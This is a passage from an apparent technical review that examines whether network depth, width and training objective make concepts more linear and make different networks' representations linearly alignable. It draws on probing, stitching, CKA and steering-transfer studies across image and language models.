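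If either ratio is zero, the final score is 1. A linear network trained on separate labels for shape and colour therefore reaches a perfect score with one hidden layer, and adding layers can't improve it.

The score can be much higher partway through training than at the end. While λ is small, each mode grows exponentially at a rate proportional to xy, so in the example the interaction mode grows at 16% of the signal mode's rate. By the time the signal has grown about 150-fold, the interaction has little more than doubled, so the ratio of interaction to signal has fallen from 1 to 0.015 and the score is 0.97. Then the signal mode slows down, the interaction catches up, and the score declines towards 0.43. Yang and colleagues prove that with smaller starting weights, the score peaks higher and stays near its peak for longer. Researchers who compare networks of different depths after the same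 number of training steps may therefore be comparing different phases of this process.

### Adding hidden layers

With L hidden layers, the ratio in the last of them ends at

ν = ν_x^(1/(L+1)) · ν_y^(L/(L+1)).

On a logarithmic scale, this lies a fraction L/(L + 1) of the way from the inputs' ratio to the targets'. The other layers' ratios are evenly spaced, with layer ℓ's at ℓ/(L + 1). For the same inputs and targets as before, the formula gives these values.

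| Hidden layers, L | ν in the last hidden layer | Score in the last hidden layer | Score in the first hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| No limit | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

Going from one hidden layer to eight raises the last layer's score by 0.07, and adding more layers can never raise it above the targets' score of 0.52. The gains also shrink quickly, from a sixth of the logarithmic distance between inputs and targets for the second hidden layer to a ninetieth for the ninth.

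The first hidden layer's score falls as the network gets deeper, because more layers share the same total change. Claim (c) is therefore true of the last hidden layer but false of the first, even in the theory most favourable to it.

Depth can also lower the last layer's score. If we swap the two ratios, so that the inputs have 0.32 and the targets 0.5, the last layer scores 0.43 with one hidden layer and 0.36 with eight. Extra layers bring the last layer closer to the targets, which makes a concept more linear only if the targets have a higher score than the inputs.

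In this result, the effect of depth comes entirely from how training distributes the computation across layers, not from capacity. A stack of linear layers computes a linear function regardless of its depth, so a deep linear network with wide enough layers can fit exactly the same functions as a shallow one.

### What the theory assumes

The exact solution requires two binary concepts whose four combinations are equally common, with signal, colour and interaction parts that are perpendicular to one another in both inputs and targets. It assumes that the output weights are always the best ones for the current features, as if they learned much faster than the rest of the network. For deep networks, it also assumes that every hidden layer strengthens a given mode by the same factor, which remains true throughout training if it is true at the start. The final values are the limits as training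 time goes to infinity.

The theory's largest assumption is that the networks are linear. Yang and colleagues extend the theory to nonlinear networks, but only those with a single, very wide hidden layer. They prove an attenuation law for these networks. Applying a leaky ReLU (a family that includes the ordinary ReLU) or the S-shaped error function to the preactivations can't bring a positive score closer to 1 and generally lowers it.

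The nonlinearity can lower the score substantially. For example, preactivations with ν = 0.4 have a score of 0.43. If colour is as strong as shape and there is no variation within the four classes, their formula gives a score of 0.24 after the nonlinearity in a very wide ReLU layer. The score falls because the ReLU is nonlinear and adds dependence on the product of shape and colour. Thobani and colleagues saw a similar drop after the nonlinearity when they predicted one network's features from another's.

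ReLU also makes the score at the end of training depend less on the targets and more on the inputs. In a linear network, ν_y = 0 guarantees a perfect score for any inputs. In a ReLU network with ν_y = 0, the preactivations reach a perfect score only if ν_x is at most 1, and the score falls to −1 as ν_x grows without limit. This complicates claim (c), because in the linear theory depth helps by bringing features closer to the targets. Nobody has derived a depth law for ReLU networks, so it isn't clear how much of this benefit remains. Networks that use the error function as their activation stay close to the linear predictions.

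### Tests on trained networks

To test the prediction about depth, Yang and colleagues trained small ResNets on computer-drawn pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres, with targets that deliberately included an interaction part (ν_y = 0.25). They trained networks with two, four, six and eight residual blocks, using 20 seeds for each depth and 32 channels in every network. The last layer's score rose with the number of blocks, and the score also rose from layer to layer within the eight-block networks.

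This is the most direct evidence for claim (c), and it is encouraging that the prediction held in convolutional networks with ReLUs. But the experiment did not hold accuracy constant, and each added block also adds weights and capacity. Widening the two-block network until it had as many weights as the eight-block one would have shown whether depth mattered apart from the number of weights. The number of training epochs was the same at every depth, so the overshoot could also have affected the comparison.

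Yang and colleagues tested the attenuation law on large pretrained models. For each layer of DINOv3, an image model from Meta, they temporarily removed the nonlinear function (a GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU) from the block just before the layer and measured the shape score again. The score rose or stayed the same in all 24 layers. In the unmodified model, it improved from layer to layer.

An experiment on Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google, tested 18 concepts of the form "the same word in another language", each with 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". The score here is the average cosine between the difference vectors of any two pairs. Removing the nonlinearity in the final block raised the average score from 0.207 to 0.242, and the score rose for every concept. Probe accuracy on new word pairs rose from 94.4% to 95.3% and fell for only one concept.

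These improvements are consistent with the attenuation law, though the score is taken after the whole block and the law applies to a single layer's features. Each experiment uses one model of fixed size, so neither varies depth.

The Gemma result also shows that a probe can be accurate even when the score is low. An average cosine of 0.207 means that the shared direction accounts for about a fifth of a difference's squared length, on average. If the remainders are unrelated to one another, they mostly cancel when we average 40 differences, and the result has a cosine of about 0.96 with the shared direction. A probe trained on 40 word pairs can then find the direction even though no single pair's difference is closely aligned with it.

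### Older accounts of what layers add

Several earlier findings made claim (c) plausible, but most of them measured something other than the consistency of a concept's direction.

The oldest explanation is that classes become easier to separate from layer to layer. *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks* (Imani, Hu and White, 2021) cites Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on each layer's features and found that classes became more linearly separable in deeper layers. The 66-layer plain network of Kornblith and colleagues was an exception. Separability is also a weaker property than abstraction. If the four kinds of object form tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, a flat boundary can separate squares from circles perfectly, yet u_red and u_blue are perpendicular and α is 0.

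Residual networks offer a more specific mechanism. In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2024) approximated each block of trained ResNets by a linear map and compared the directions that the blocks amplify most. These directions agreed closely across blocks, and in fully connected networks there were at most as many of them as classes. The amount a block added along its strongest direction fell in inverse proportion to the block's position. If block i adds 1/i of the current value, a component that starts at 1 becomes 2, then 3, then 4. An input's representation therefore moves in equal steps along a straight line, as Li and Papyan observed. The class averages also grew relative to the spread within each class.

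The pattern disappeared without residual connections, so it isn't a general effect of depth. It appeared in networks of various depths and widths, but the experiments did not show that more blocks made it stronger, and they did not include transformers. The straight line is the path of one input through successive layers, whereas claim (c) requires many inputs to differ in the same direction within one layer. Blocks that amplify class directions will make the classes more distinct, but this doesn't help with concepts that the labels don't encode.

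Another group of studies measured how well a network's kernel matches the labels. The kernel in question is usually the neural tangent kernel that Hanin and Nica studied, which describes the effect of training steps. Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, derived its final form on the training inputs for a linear network with L hidden layers, one output and small starting weights:

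K ∝ L·yyᵀ + K₀,

where y lists the targets and K₀ is the part that doesn't depend on them. The label term grows with L. For inputs with ten independent directions of equal variance, the alignment between K and the labels works out at 0.55 with one hidden layer and 0.95 with eight, where 1 is perfect. Shan and Bordelon also found stronger alignment in deeper ReLU networks trained to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, saw the same trend in fully connected networks on handwritten digits.

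This result doesn't directly support claim (c), because the tangent kernel sums over all the network's weights. In the linear derivation, the factor L appears because each of the L layers contributes one copy of the label term. By then, every hidden layer's weight matrix has shrunk to a single direction, so each hidden layer contains only the target, whether there is one such layer or eight. Depth here increases the kernel's alignment without making any layer's features more linear. Baratin and colleagues also expected the alignment of individual layers' kernels to increase steadily towards the output, but they found relatively low alignment in the very top layers and could not explain it.

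Imani and colleagues did measure features, using a score that is high if the labels lie along the directions in which the features vary most. Training raised the score in every type of network they tried, and in trained networks it was higher in layers closer to the output. Untrained networks showed the reverse order, so training produced the pattern. They state in the abstract that depth increases alignment, but when they varied the number of layers in plain networks with 128 units per layer, the final layer's alignment did not consistently rise with depth. They suggest that adding layers without residual connections may make such networks harder to train.

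Their experiments on transfer show a drawback of layers close to the output. They trained networks on rules of the form "if A is above 0.5, return B, otherwise return C", then measured alignment with a related rule that used the same three variables in different roles. Alignment with the original rule rose from layer to layer, but alignment with the related rule did not. This fits the theory of Yang and colleagues, in which later layers resemble the targets more, so concepts in the targets become clearer while others may not.

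### Total depth and position in the network

Many of these results compare layers within a single network. They show that the eighth layer encodes a concept more linearly than the second, but not that the last layer of a 16-layer network does so more linearly than the last layer of an eight-layer one. In the linear theory, a layer's position has a much larger effect than the network's total depth. In the example's eight-layer network, the score rises by 0.14 from the first layer to the last, twice as much as the last layer's score rises when the network grows from one hidden layer to eight.

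Lee and colleagues review studies of language models in which linear probes and steering worked best in the middle layers, rather than improving steadily from layer to layer. For sentiment and toxicity, both peaked there and then declined towards the output. In a 28-layer model, the fifteenth layer was best for a group of concepts that included truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy. Representations of time and place stopped improving about halfway through the network. Researchers found nonlinear representations, such as numbers arranged in a spiral, most often in the last layer.

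One would expect the opposite from the proofs, which apply only to the last layer, where the softmax and the usual training loss favour linear structure. Lee and colleagues list the discrepancy as an open problem.

One possible explanation is that the first and last layers of a language model have to handle particular words, which leaves the middle layers for meaning. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* reviews a study of multilingual models in which representations of different languages grew more similar until about three-quarters of the way through the layers, then less similar. Features near the input and output seem to be specific to a language, while those in between seem more conceptual.

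The linear theory can't produce such a peak at the end of training, because its ratio ν changes steadily from the inputs' value to the targets' value. The highest score is therefore always at one end of the network. If both the input and output words have a low score for some concept, the theory predicts a low score in every layer. Nonlinear layers are one possible source of the peak, since they can compute quantities that aren't weighted sums of the input.

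A peak in the middle also makes it harder to test the effect of total depth. Comparing the networks' last layers would miss the layers where the concept is clearest. Comparing each network's best layer would again favour the deeper network, which has more layers to choose from. The ideal test would use networks that differ only in depth and have the same loss, and report the score at every relative depth. The studies that Lee and colleagues review instead compare the layers of existing models.

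### What a successful probe leaves open

The usual evidence that a concept is linear is probe accuracy, which tends to improve with model size. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that this evidence is weak, because a linear probe will be accurate on any sufficiently rich set of features, including random ones.

One demonstration used a simulated world with only two underlying quantities. A fixed random function turned them into 256 inputs for a small ReLU network. When the network had about 100 units, a linear probe could recover both quantities almost perfectly before any training. The probe did no better on a network trained to report the quantities.

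Running the regression in reverse separated the two cases. Reverse R² measures how much of the features' variance a linear function of the concepts can explain. With 1,024 units, it was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for a trained one, and 0.99 for one trained with weight decay, although the probe's R² was 1.000 for both trained networks. Weight decay probably helps because it penalizes the large output weights needed to read a concept from a low-variance direction.

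Pretrained image models fall in between. Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes of people and animals in each of two styles and probed DINOv3-B, a smaller version of the DINOv3 model above, for 12 position coordinates. The probes reached an R² of 0.88, but the positions explained only 18% of the features' variance, compared with 2% in an untrained copy. No 12 quantities could have explained all of the variance. In one of the styles, the most they could have explained was 61%, and the positions explained about a third of that.

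They also trained probes on one drawing style and tested them on the other, which is similar to the abstraction score. The average correlation with the true positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles, compared with 0.51 and 0.23 in the untrained network. Pretraining therefore produces directions that partly carry over to a new context.

From the smallest to the largest of the three DINOv3 models tested, the R² of the probes rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the share of variance explained by the positions fell from 0.257 to 0.169. The largest model is both wider and deeper than the smallest, so the comparison can't separate the effect of depth from that of width. But it shows that concepts can be easier to read from a network's activity even when they account for less of the variance in that activity.

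A concept can be a direction even if its share is low. Kutluozen and colleagues note that their measure gives little weight to directions with low variance. The abstraction score has the opposite limitation, because it isn't affected by variance unrelated to the concept. Adding 1,000 units that vary a lot but have nothing to do with shape or colour wouldn't change the class averages, so the score would stay the same. A concept can therefore have a score of 1 and account for almost none of what the layer represents.

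### From linear concepts to linear alignment

Even if depth makes concepts more linear, we can conclude that deep networks also match each other better only if both networks encode the same concepts and those concepts make up most of the variance in the network we want to predict.

Suppose a linear probe recovers the concepts from network A with an R² of f, the same for every combination of them, and the concepts account for a share s of network B's variance. If the rest of B's activity is unrelated to anything in A, the best linear map from A to B has

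R² = f·s.

Better probes raise f, but the product stays low if s is small. For two hypothetical seeds of each DINOv3 model, the figures above give 0.855 × 0.257 = 0.22 for the small model and 0.914 × 0.169 = 0.15 for the large one. The concepts are easier to read in the large model, but they contribute almost a third less to the match.

The actual match between such seeds could be far higher, because the rest of their activity may also be related. Twelve positions are a small part of what an image model has to represent. But most of the match would then come from features that nobody has named or shown to be linear concepts, and the linearity of the named features would explain little of it.

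Networks trained on the same targets are more likely to share concepts near the output, because later layers resemble the targets more closely.

The theory of Yang and colleagues meets both premises, so it is a useful check on whether claim (c) would support claim (b). In the long run, the relative strengths of the modes in the last hidden layer depend only on the inputs, the targets and the number of layers, so two seeds end up matching exactly, apart from a rotation and rescaling. This is already true with one hidden layer. Going to eight layers raises the concept's score from 0.43 to 0.50 but doesn't change the match between seeds.

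## How far the pattern carries across architectures, objectives and datasets

Most experiments on width and depth compared networks that differed in little besides size and seed. Linear maps between quite different networks often work well too, but when architecture, training objective or data vary, size is a poor predictor of how well two networks match. Accuracy, training objective and, for language models, how the model splits text into tokens are better predictors.

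### Ten image classifiers

McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces*, studied ten convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They fitted a linear map from each network's features just before the classifier to every other's. At this layer, all ten networks have to encode the same 1,000 classes. They fitted the maps on 1.3 million training images without using the labels, then fed the mapped features into the other network's classifier and measured accuracy on 50,000 other images.

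Most maps lost little accuracy. The median change was −1.9% and the worst was −11.6%, relative to the accuracy of the network supplying the features. The table shows the change for each network's features with two of the ten classifiers.

| Network supplying the features | Weights | Last-layer units | Own accuracy | Change with ResNet-v1-152's classifier | Change with NASNet-Large's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
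| Inception-v1 | 5M | 1,024 | 71.1% | −3.7% | −8.6% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 7M | 1,792 | 74.6% | −4.0% | −7.3% |
| Inception-v2 | 11M | 1,024 | 73.9% | −1.6% | −4.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 24M | 2,048 | 78.9% | −1.2% | −2.3% |
| Inception-v4 | 43M | 1,536 | 80.4% | −0.8% | −1.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 56M | 1,536 | 81.2% | −0.5% | −0.5% |
| ResNet-v1-152 | 60M | 2,048 | 78.8% | – | −4.5% |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 60M | 2,048 | 78.7% | −1.1% | −4.2% |
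| PNASNet-Large | 86M | 4,320 | 82.9% | −0.5% | −0.1% |
| NASNet-Large | 89M | 4,032 | 82.7% | −0.4% | – |

Larger networks usually lost less, but they were also more accurate. Inception-v3 and the two ResNets can be roughly compared at matched accuracy, since all three score between 78.7% and 78.9% and have 2,048 units in the last layer. The ResNets have 152 layers and 60 million weights, while Inception-v3 has fewer than 50 layers and 24 million weights. Yet the ResNets lost almost twice as much as Inception-v3 with NASNet-Large's classifier, and they also lost more with MobileNet-v2's. This comparison doesn't support claim (b), though three networks of different designs can't settle it.

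Accuracy after mapping is also an odd measure of how well two networks' features match. If a map reproduced the second network's features perfectly, the hybrid would have the second network's accuracy, but its accuracy stayed close to the first network's. ResNet-v2-152's classifier scores 78.7% on its own features and 82.5% on mapped features from PNASNet-Large, so the map can't have reproduced the ResNet's features on many of the images that the ResNet gets wrong.

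McNeely-White and colleagues prove a related warning. Let C_A and C_B be the weight matrices of the two classifiers. If C_B has full rank, as it does for all ten networks, it has a right inverse C_B⁺, and the map C_B⁺C_A gives

C_B (C_B⁺C_A) f_A(x) = C_A f_A(x)

for every image x. The hybrid then has exactly the first network's accuracy, even if the second network's features are random numbers. They avoided this trap by fitting each map to the features alone, without using either classifier. As a control, they also included an untrained PNASNet-Large. Maps into its features gave accuracy no better than guessing, and maps from its features reached 5.5% at most.

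The control shows that the method doesn't succeed with just any features. But every network has more last-layer units than there are classes, so a map may need only well-separated classes to succeed, as in Smith and colleagues' stitching experiments. The control can't rule this out, because an untrained network doesn't separate the classes well. The result therefore shows that the ten networks separate the same classes, but it is weaker evidence that they arrange the images within each class similarly.

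### Four face-recognition networks

Face recognition is a better test because the people in the test photographs are not classes that the networks learned. McNeely-White and colleagues compared four face recognition networks with 512 features each. Such a network measures the angle between two photographs' feature vectors to determine whether they show the same person. The researchers fitted each map between networks on 2,700 pairs of photographs of the same person, then compared one network's mapped features with another's unmapped features on new pairs.

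The networks' own accuracies ranged from 98.7% to 99.5%, and mapping reduced them by at most 1%, even between networks trained on different collections of faces. Without a map, accuracy was close to chance. Larger networks showed no visible benefit. Mapping the features of a MobileNet-v2, a network designed to be small, reduced accuracy by 0.2–0.6%, and mapping those of a ResNet-50 reduced it by 0.6–0.9%. These differences are about as large as the uncertainty in the scores.

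### Three kinds of map at every layer

Both of these experiments used only the last layer. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared networks at every convolutional layer. They describe the study as covering dozens of vision models, but the main experiments use four architectures: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG16 and VGG19. They trained two seeds of each on CIFAR-100 and two on ImageNet. For each layer, they used three kinds of map to predict one network's activations from the other's, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out images.

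A general linear map aligned the features best, a rotation did nearly as well, and a one-to-one matching of units did clearly worse. The same order held for a self-supervised ResNet-50, a vision transformer and small language models. In these networks, the features learned from two seeds therefore differ mostly by a rotation, and letting the map also stretch some directions improves the alignment only a little.

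For unit matching, they also report the lowest and highest scores among the layers of each network.

| Network | CIFAR-100, lowest to highest | ImageNet, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.20 to 0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.25 to 0.83 | 0.23 to 0.79 |
| VGG16 | 0.28 to 0.77 | 0.29 to 0.75 |
| VGG19 | 0.27 to 0.76 | 0.29 to 0.80 |

In three of the four comparisons, the deeper network has a somewhat higher maximum than the shallower one from the same family, while the minimum hardly changes. A deeper network has more layers from which to draw a maximum, and ResNet-50 also has wider layers than ResNet-18. These figures are the closest the study comes to a test of total depth, and they show no clear effect.

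Although unit matching did worst, it showed that individual units in convolutional networks correspond to some extent between seeds. When Kapoor and colleagues randomly rotated one network's features before matching, the highest score for ResNet-18 on ImageNet fell from 0.72 to 0.58. The random rotation made no difference in vision transformers, so transformers trained from different seeds share a feature space but not the individual units that span it.

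A layer's position mattered more. In the convolutional networks and the vision transformer, all three scores were highest in the first layers and fell towards the output. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, they stayed high throughout, so early layers do not always match best.

### Most of the match appears in the first epoch

Kapoor and colleagues also measured the match during training. They trained the ImageNet networks for 80 epochs (passes through the training set) and the CIFAR-100 networks for 100. The match under a rotation nearly reached its final level after the first epoch, while accuracy kept rising. The result was similar when they compared partly trained networks with a fully trained one. In Pythia-160m, the match peaked after about 8–10 billion tokens and then levelled off or declined slightly, although the model's predictions improved until training ended at 300 billion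 tokens.

This counts against the idea that networks match mainly because they are approaching the same best solution, since the match should then keep improving as they get closer to it. Networks trained from different seeds share their architecture and the statistics of their inputs from the first step. For instance, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and edges are common, so any network of small filters will soon learn to respond to edges. The first convolutional layers matched well even before training, because an untrained first layer computes a nearly linear function of the image. Training barely changed their match and sometimes reduced it.

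Bordelon and Pehlevan's averaging theory fits these results too, since it doesn't require the seeds to reach a solution before they agree.

The finding does not rule out the capacity explanation. A network can learn a good deal about the task in one epoch of ImageNet, which contains 1.3 million labelled photographs, and Kapoor and colleagues did not measure the match within that first epoch. They found the same early rise in the self-supervised network, which uses no labels but still has a task to learn. Training on shuffled labels would better separate the influence of the images from that of the task.

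The other reason is that a rotation score depends mostly on the directions with the most variance, which networks tend to learn first. Agreement on lower-variance directions could keep growing without much effect on the score. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss such later changes.

The result makes the width experiment of Morcos and colleagues harder to interpret. Across their networks, accuracy and similarity rose together almost perfectly. If accuracy produced the similarity, the two should also rise together within a single training run, but after the first epoch they mostly don't. Some property of wide networks may instead raise both. The studies used different measures, so this is only a suggestion.

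### Unfamiliar images

Features that match between networks on familiar photographs may not match on other kinds of images. Kapoor and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on 17 altered sets of images, including sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with false colours or added noise. Early layers matched about as well on these as on ordinary photographs, but later layers matched less well. The drop was larger on image sets where the networks were less accurate, and this relationship was stronger in layers closer to the output.

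This is probably because early layers respond to edges and textures, which a sketch or a noisy photograph still contains, while later layers respond to combinations of these that training on ordinary photographs has tuned. Two networks can therefore respond similarly to a photograph of a dog but differently to its silhouette. Later layers also have more channels, which may contribute because a map fitted on a small set of images will predict them less reliably.

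For interpretability, this means that a map fitted on ordinary inputs is least trustworthy on unusual inputs and in late layers, where researchers may most want to use it. It also means that the result of comparing deep and shallow networks could depend on the test images.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

The pattern across layers can reverse between different architectures. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a 2025 survey, cites a CKA comparison of convolutional networks with vision transformers in which the early layers differed and the later ones converged. A convolutional layer sees only a small patch of the image at each position, while a transformer's first layer can combine distant patches, which may explain the early difference. The strong match between early layers of networks trained from different seeds therefore seems to depend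 partly on a shared architecture.

The training objective has its largest effect on the final layers. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* cites a comparison of supervised networks, which learn from labels, with self-supervised ones, which learn from images alone. Their middle layers were very similar, but their final layers diverged, with the supervised networks emphasising differences between classes. The proof that last layers must align applies to networks with the same output probabilities, so it does not imply that these final layers should match.

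### Training objective against size

Ciernik and colleagues (2024) make the broadest comparison of these factors in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. They computed linear CKA between 64 vision models on 23 sets of images, then tested whether the pairs most alike on one set were also most alike on another. They call the correlation between the pairs' scores on two sets the consistency of the similarities. Suppose three pairs of models score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 on holiday photographs and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 on medical scans. Every pair is less alike on the scans, but the correlation is 1 because every score falls by 0.2.

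Ciernik and colleagues found an average consistency of 0.76, which depended mainly on the training objective. Consistency was highest among self-supervised models and lowest between supervised classifiers and models trained to match images to captions. The image-caption models had the most similar representations. When the researchers plotted the models so that similar ones lay close together, they found clusters by objective but no obvious clusters by architecture or size. Size had a smaller influence on consistency, with models of similar size giving more consistent results than models of very different sizes.

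The training objective therefore matters more than model size in this collection. It is harder to tell whether training data also matters more than size, because objective and data overlap. Only the image-caption models were trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, was a supervised classifier. For models trained on large and varied datasets, the amount of data seemed to matter little, but training on less varied data noticeably changed the consistency.

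On ImageNet, Ciernik and colleagues found that many pairs of highly accurate models were dissimilar, and that a small gap in accuracy was only a weak sign of similarity. On sets of closely related classes, such as kinds of flower, accurate models were nearly always alike. They suggest that models can classify varied photographs correctly in several ways, such as by recognising an object from its background, but have fewer ways to tell similar flowers apart. This resembles the contravariance principle, except that here the test images vary and the models stay the same.

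These results are consistent with claim (a), which compares large networks trained with the same objective on the same dataset. They show that size alone is a weak predictor of whether two models from different sources will match. The study measured similarity with CKA and didn't fit linear maps, so models it found dissimilar could still be linearly related.

### Small and large language models of the same family

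Language models are well suited to testing the effect of size because developers release families of them in several sizes. Chen and colleagues, whose work on transferring feature dictionaries was discussed earlier, fitted linear maps with an offset between a small and a large model in each of three families. They ran the lower layers of one model and the upper layers of the other as a hybrid, and measured its loss in predicting the next token.

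| Models | Loss of each alone | Small into large: rise over the large model | Large into small: rise over the small model | Variance a dictionary misses: in the small model, then transferred to the large one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60, 3.14 | 27% | 17% | 0.17, 0.52 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07, 2.77 | 11% | 9.1% | 0.11, 0.39 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52, 2.36 | 39% | 8.3% | 0.21, 0.42 |

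The penalty for going from a large model to a small one shrinks as the models grow, but the penalty for going from small to large is highest for the largest pair. The extra variance that a dictionary misses after transfer falls from 0.35 to 0.28 to 0.21 as the models grow, which would fit a better match between larger models. But these three pairs can't establish a trend, because the families use different dictionaries, training data and tokenizers, and Chen and colleagues joined the Gemma models about three-quarters of the way up and the others at or below the middle.

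To find out which kinds of features transfer, Chen and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, so that a list of fruit might become a list of animals. They classed features that stayed active in every version as structural and the rest as semantic. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. They suggest that a larger model uses most of its extra dimensions for more specific meanings that the small model lacks. A few features with a known function, such as one that turns off an attention head, kept that function after the transfer.

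Transferring steering directions between models also gave mixed results. A direction found in the 2B Gemma model made the 9B model answer in German 83% of the time, against 85% for a direction found in the 9B model itself. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%, and for Estonian 0% and 36%. Transfer worked better for languages that are common in web text, perhaps because both models represent them well. The transferred direction sometimes did better than the 9B model's own (56% against 7% for Italian), so steering success is a noisy measure of how well the features match.

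*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* proposes a general explanation for such transfers, which is that models with the same tokenizer and training data represent one universal set of features, each through a projection that fits its own width. If two models activate the same features to the same degree, a linear map with an offset should connect their representations. The main test again maps steering directions from the 2B to the 9B Gemma model. On most of the multiple-choice tasks, the transferred directions shifted the larger model's answers much as its own directions did.

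A second piece of evidence in that paper is weaker than it looks. The paper compares dictionaries of 16,384 directions from the two Gemma models, using a linear map to predict the small model's dictionary from the large model's. The total error was about 114, far below the error for random matrices. Dictionary directions usually have length 1. If these do, the small model's dictionary has a norm of √16,384 = 128, and an error of 114 leaves 79% of its squared norm unexplained. With 3,584 predictors and 16,384 rows, a regression explains about 22% of pure noise, which would leave an error of 113. The result is therefore about what two unrelated dictionaries would give, and the random matrices probably did worse only because their entries were larger. The test also pairs directions by their position in each dictionary, which is arbitrary when the dictionaries are trained separately.

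The steering results don't depend on this, so it doesn't refute the hypothesis. But steering tests only a few directions, and a map could transfer those well while predicting most of the large model's activity badly. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* also leaves open how much two models can differ in size before the maps stop working, and whether the maps work between model families.

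Comparisons within a model family can't isolate the effect of depth, because width changes too. From Gemma-2 2B to 9B, the number of layers rises from 26 to 42 and the width from 2,304 to 3,584. GPT-2 medium has twice as many layers as GPT-2 small and is a third wider. In every family the larger model also has a lower loss, and in some families it was trained on more text. Pythia comes closest to a controlled comparison because all its models were trained on the same text in the same order, but their width, depth and loss still change together. These maps, like those of Csordás and colleagues, also connect a small model to a large one, so they don't test claim (a).

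### Language models from different families

*Ventriloquist LLMs* covers the widest range of model sizes, with 34 pairs of models from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. It uses one model's output layer to read another model's mapped states. The results below are for 100 multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%.

| Model supplying the hidden states | Own accuracy | Accuracy through another model's output layer |
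|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 68% (Llama-3-8B), 69% (Llama-3.2-1B), 68% (Gemma-3-270M) |
| Llama-3-8B | 58% | 48% (Qwen2.5-7B), 58% (Llama-3.2-1B), 49% (Gemma-3-270M) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 42% | 36% (Llama-3-8B), 28% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Gemma-3-270M | 22% | 20% (Llama-3-8B), 21% (Qwen2.5-7B) |

As with the image classifiers, accuracy depends mostly on the model that supplies the features. Gemma-3-270M can't answer the questions itself, but its output layer scores 68% when it receives mapped states from Qwen. Choosing among four letters requires only a few directions, so a map can score well on this task while missing most of what either model represents.

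Writing free text is more demanding. Among 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters each, text quality had a correlation of 0.90 with how often the two tokenizers split text the same way. Pairs whose tokenizers agreed on at least 67% of tokens wrote coherent answers, while those with 24% agreement or less failed. The final hidden state mainly encodes which token comes next, so models with different tokens encode different things there. Failure at this task is therefore weak evidence about whether their earlier layers match.

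Pairs with a source model below 4 billion parameters did worse, whatever their tokenizers. *Ventriloquist LLMs* treats this threshold as a minimum size for alignment, but small models also write worse on their own. Human raters gave the better models 4.5 out of 5 alone and 3.0 when mapped, and the weaker ones 2.5 and 1.1. Mapping lowered the scores by about the same amount in both groups, although 1.1 is so close to the bottom of the scale that the weaker models' actual loss may be larger.

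The finding that only the last one or two layers align may partly reflect how the middle layers were tested. The experiment appears to have mapped one model's state to the other's middle-layer state and then applied the output layer directly, skipping all the layers in between. A model's own middle-layer states often make little sense when decoded this way, so even a perfect map could have scored zero. Chen and colleagues' hybrids ran the remaining layers and worked from the middle of the network, though within a single model family.

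The text used to fit a map also matters, because a map can fit one kind of text well and still lose distinctions that are important in another. In a separate test on models that turn texts into vectors for classification, *Ventriloquist LLMs* fitted maps on general text such as Wikipedia and film reviews. On news topics, a classifier using the mapped vectors reached 71–86% accuracy, compared with 92–93% for the target model. On question types, it reached only 58–66%, compared with 95–97%. Maps fitted on each task's own text lowered accuracy by at most six points.

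### Data and competence at a similar size

Models of about the same size can match well or badly. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared five models of roughly a billion parameters, each built by a different group for a different language. CKA between their last layers ranged from 0.61 to 0.84 for matched texts and averaged 0.18 for mismatched texts. In a family of smaller single-language models, CKA rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes.

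A difference in competence between models can look like an effect of scale. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) fitted a rotation between the word vectors of a small French model and those of GPT-2, and found the right translation for 69% of held-out words. The figure was only 25% with an English model of matching architecture that had failed to learn grammar, even though that model had trained on 71 times as much text as the French one. The test used only 48 held-out word pairs and one failed model.

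The choice of test sentences also has a large effect. Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models by correlating the distances between sentences in one model with those in another. The correlation was about 0.53 across all pairs of sentences but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. Agreement was highest for natural sentences, lower for lists of words (0.38) and lowest for lists of made-up words (0.31). Fitted linear maps gave the same order. The advantage of natural sentences was larger in later layers than in the first, much as later layers of image networks diverged most on unfamiliar pictures.

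The word "scale" in the title of Wu and Khosla's paper refers to the scale of the comparison, from near neighbours to the whole set of sentences. They did not test whether larger models match better. They do remark that size trends largely disappear for global similarity after calibration, but this summarises the retest by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, which compared vision models with language models. The remark is therefore not independent evidence about size in pairs of language models.
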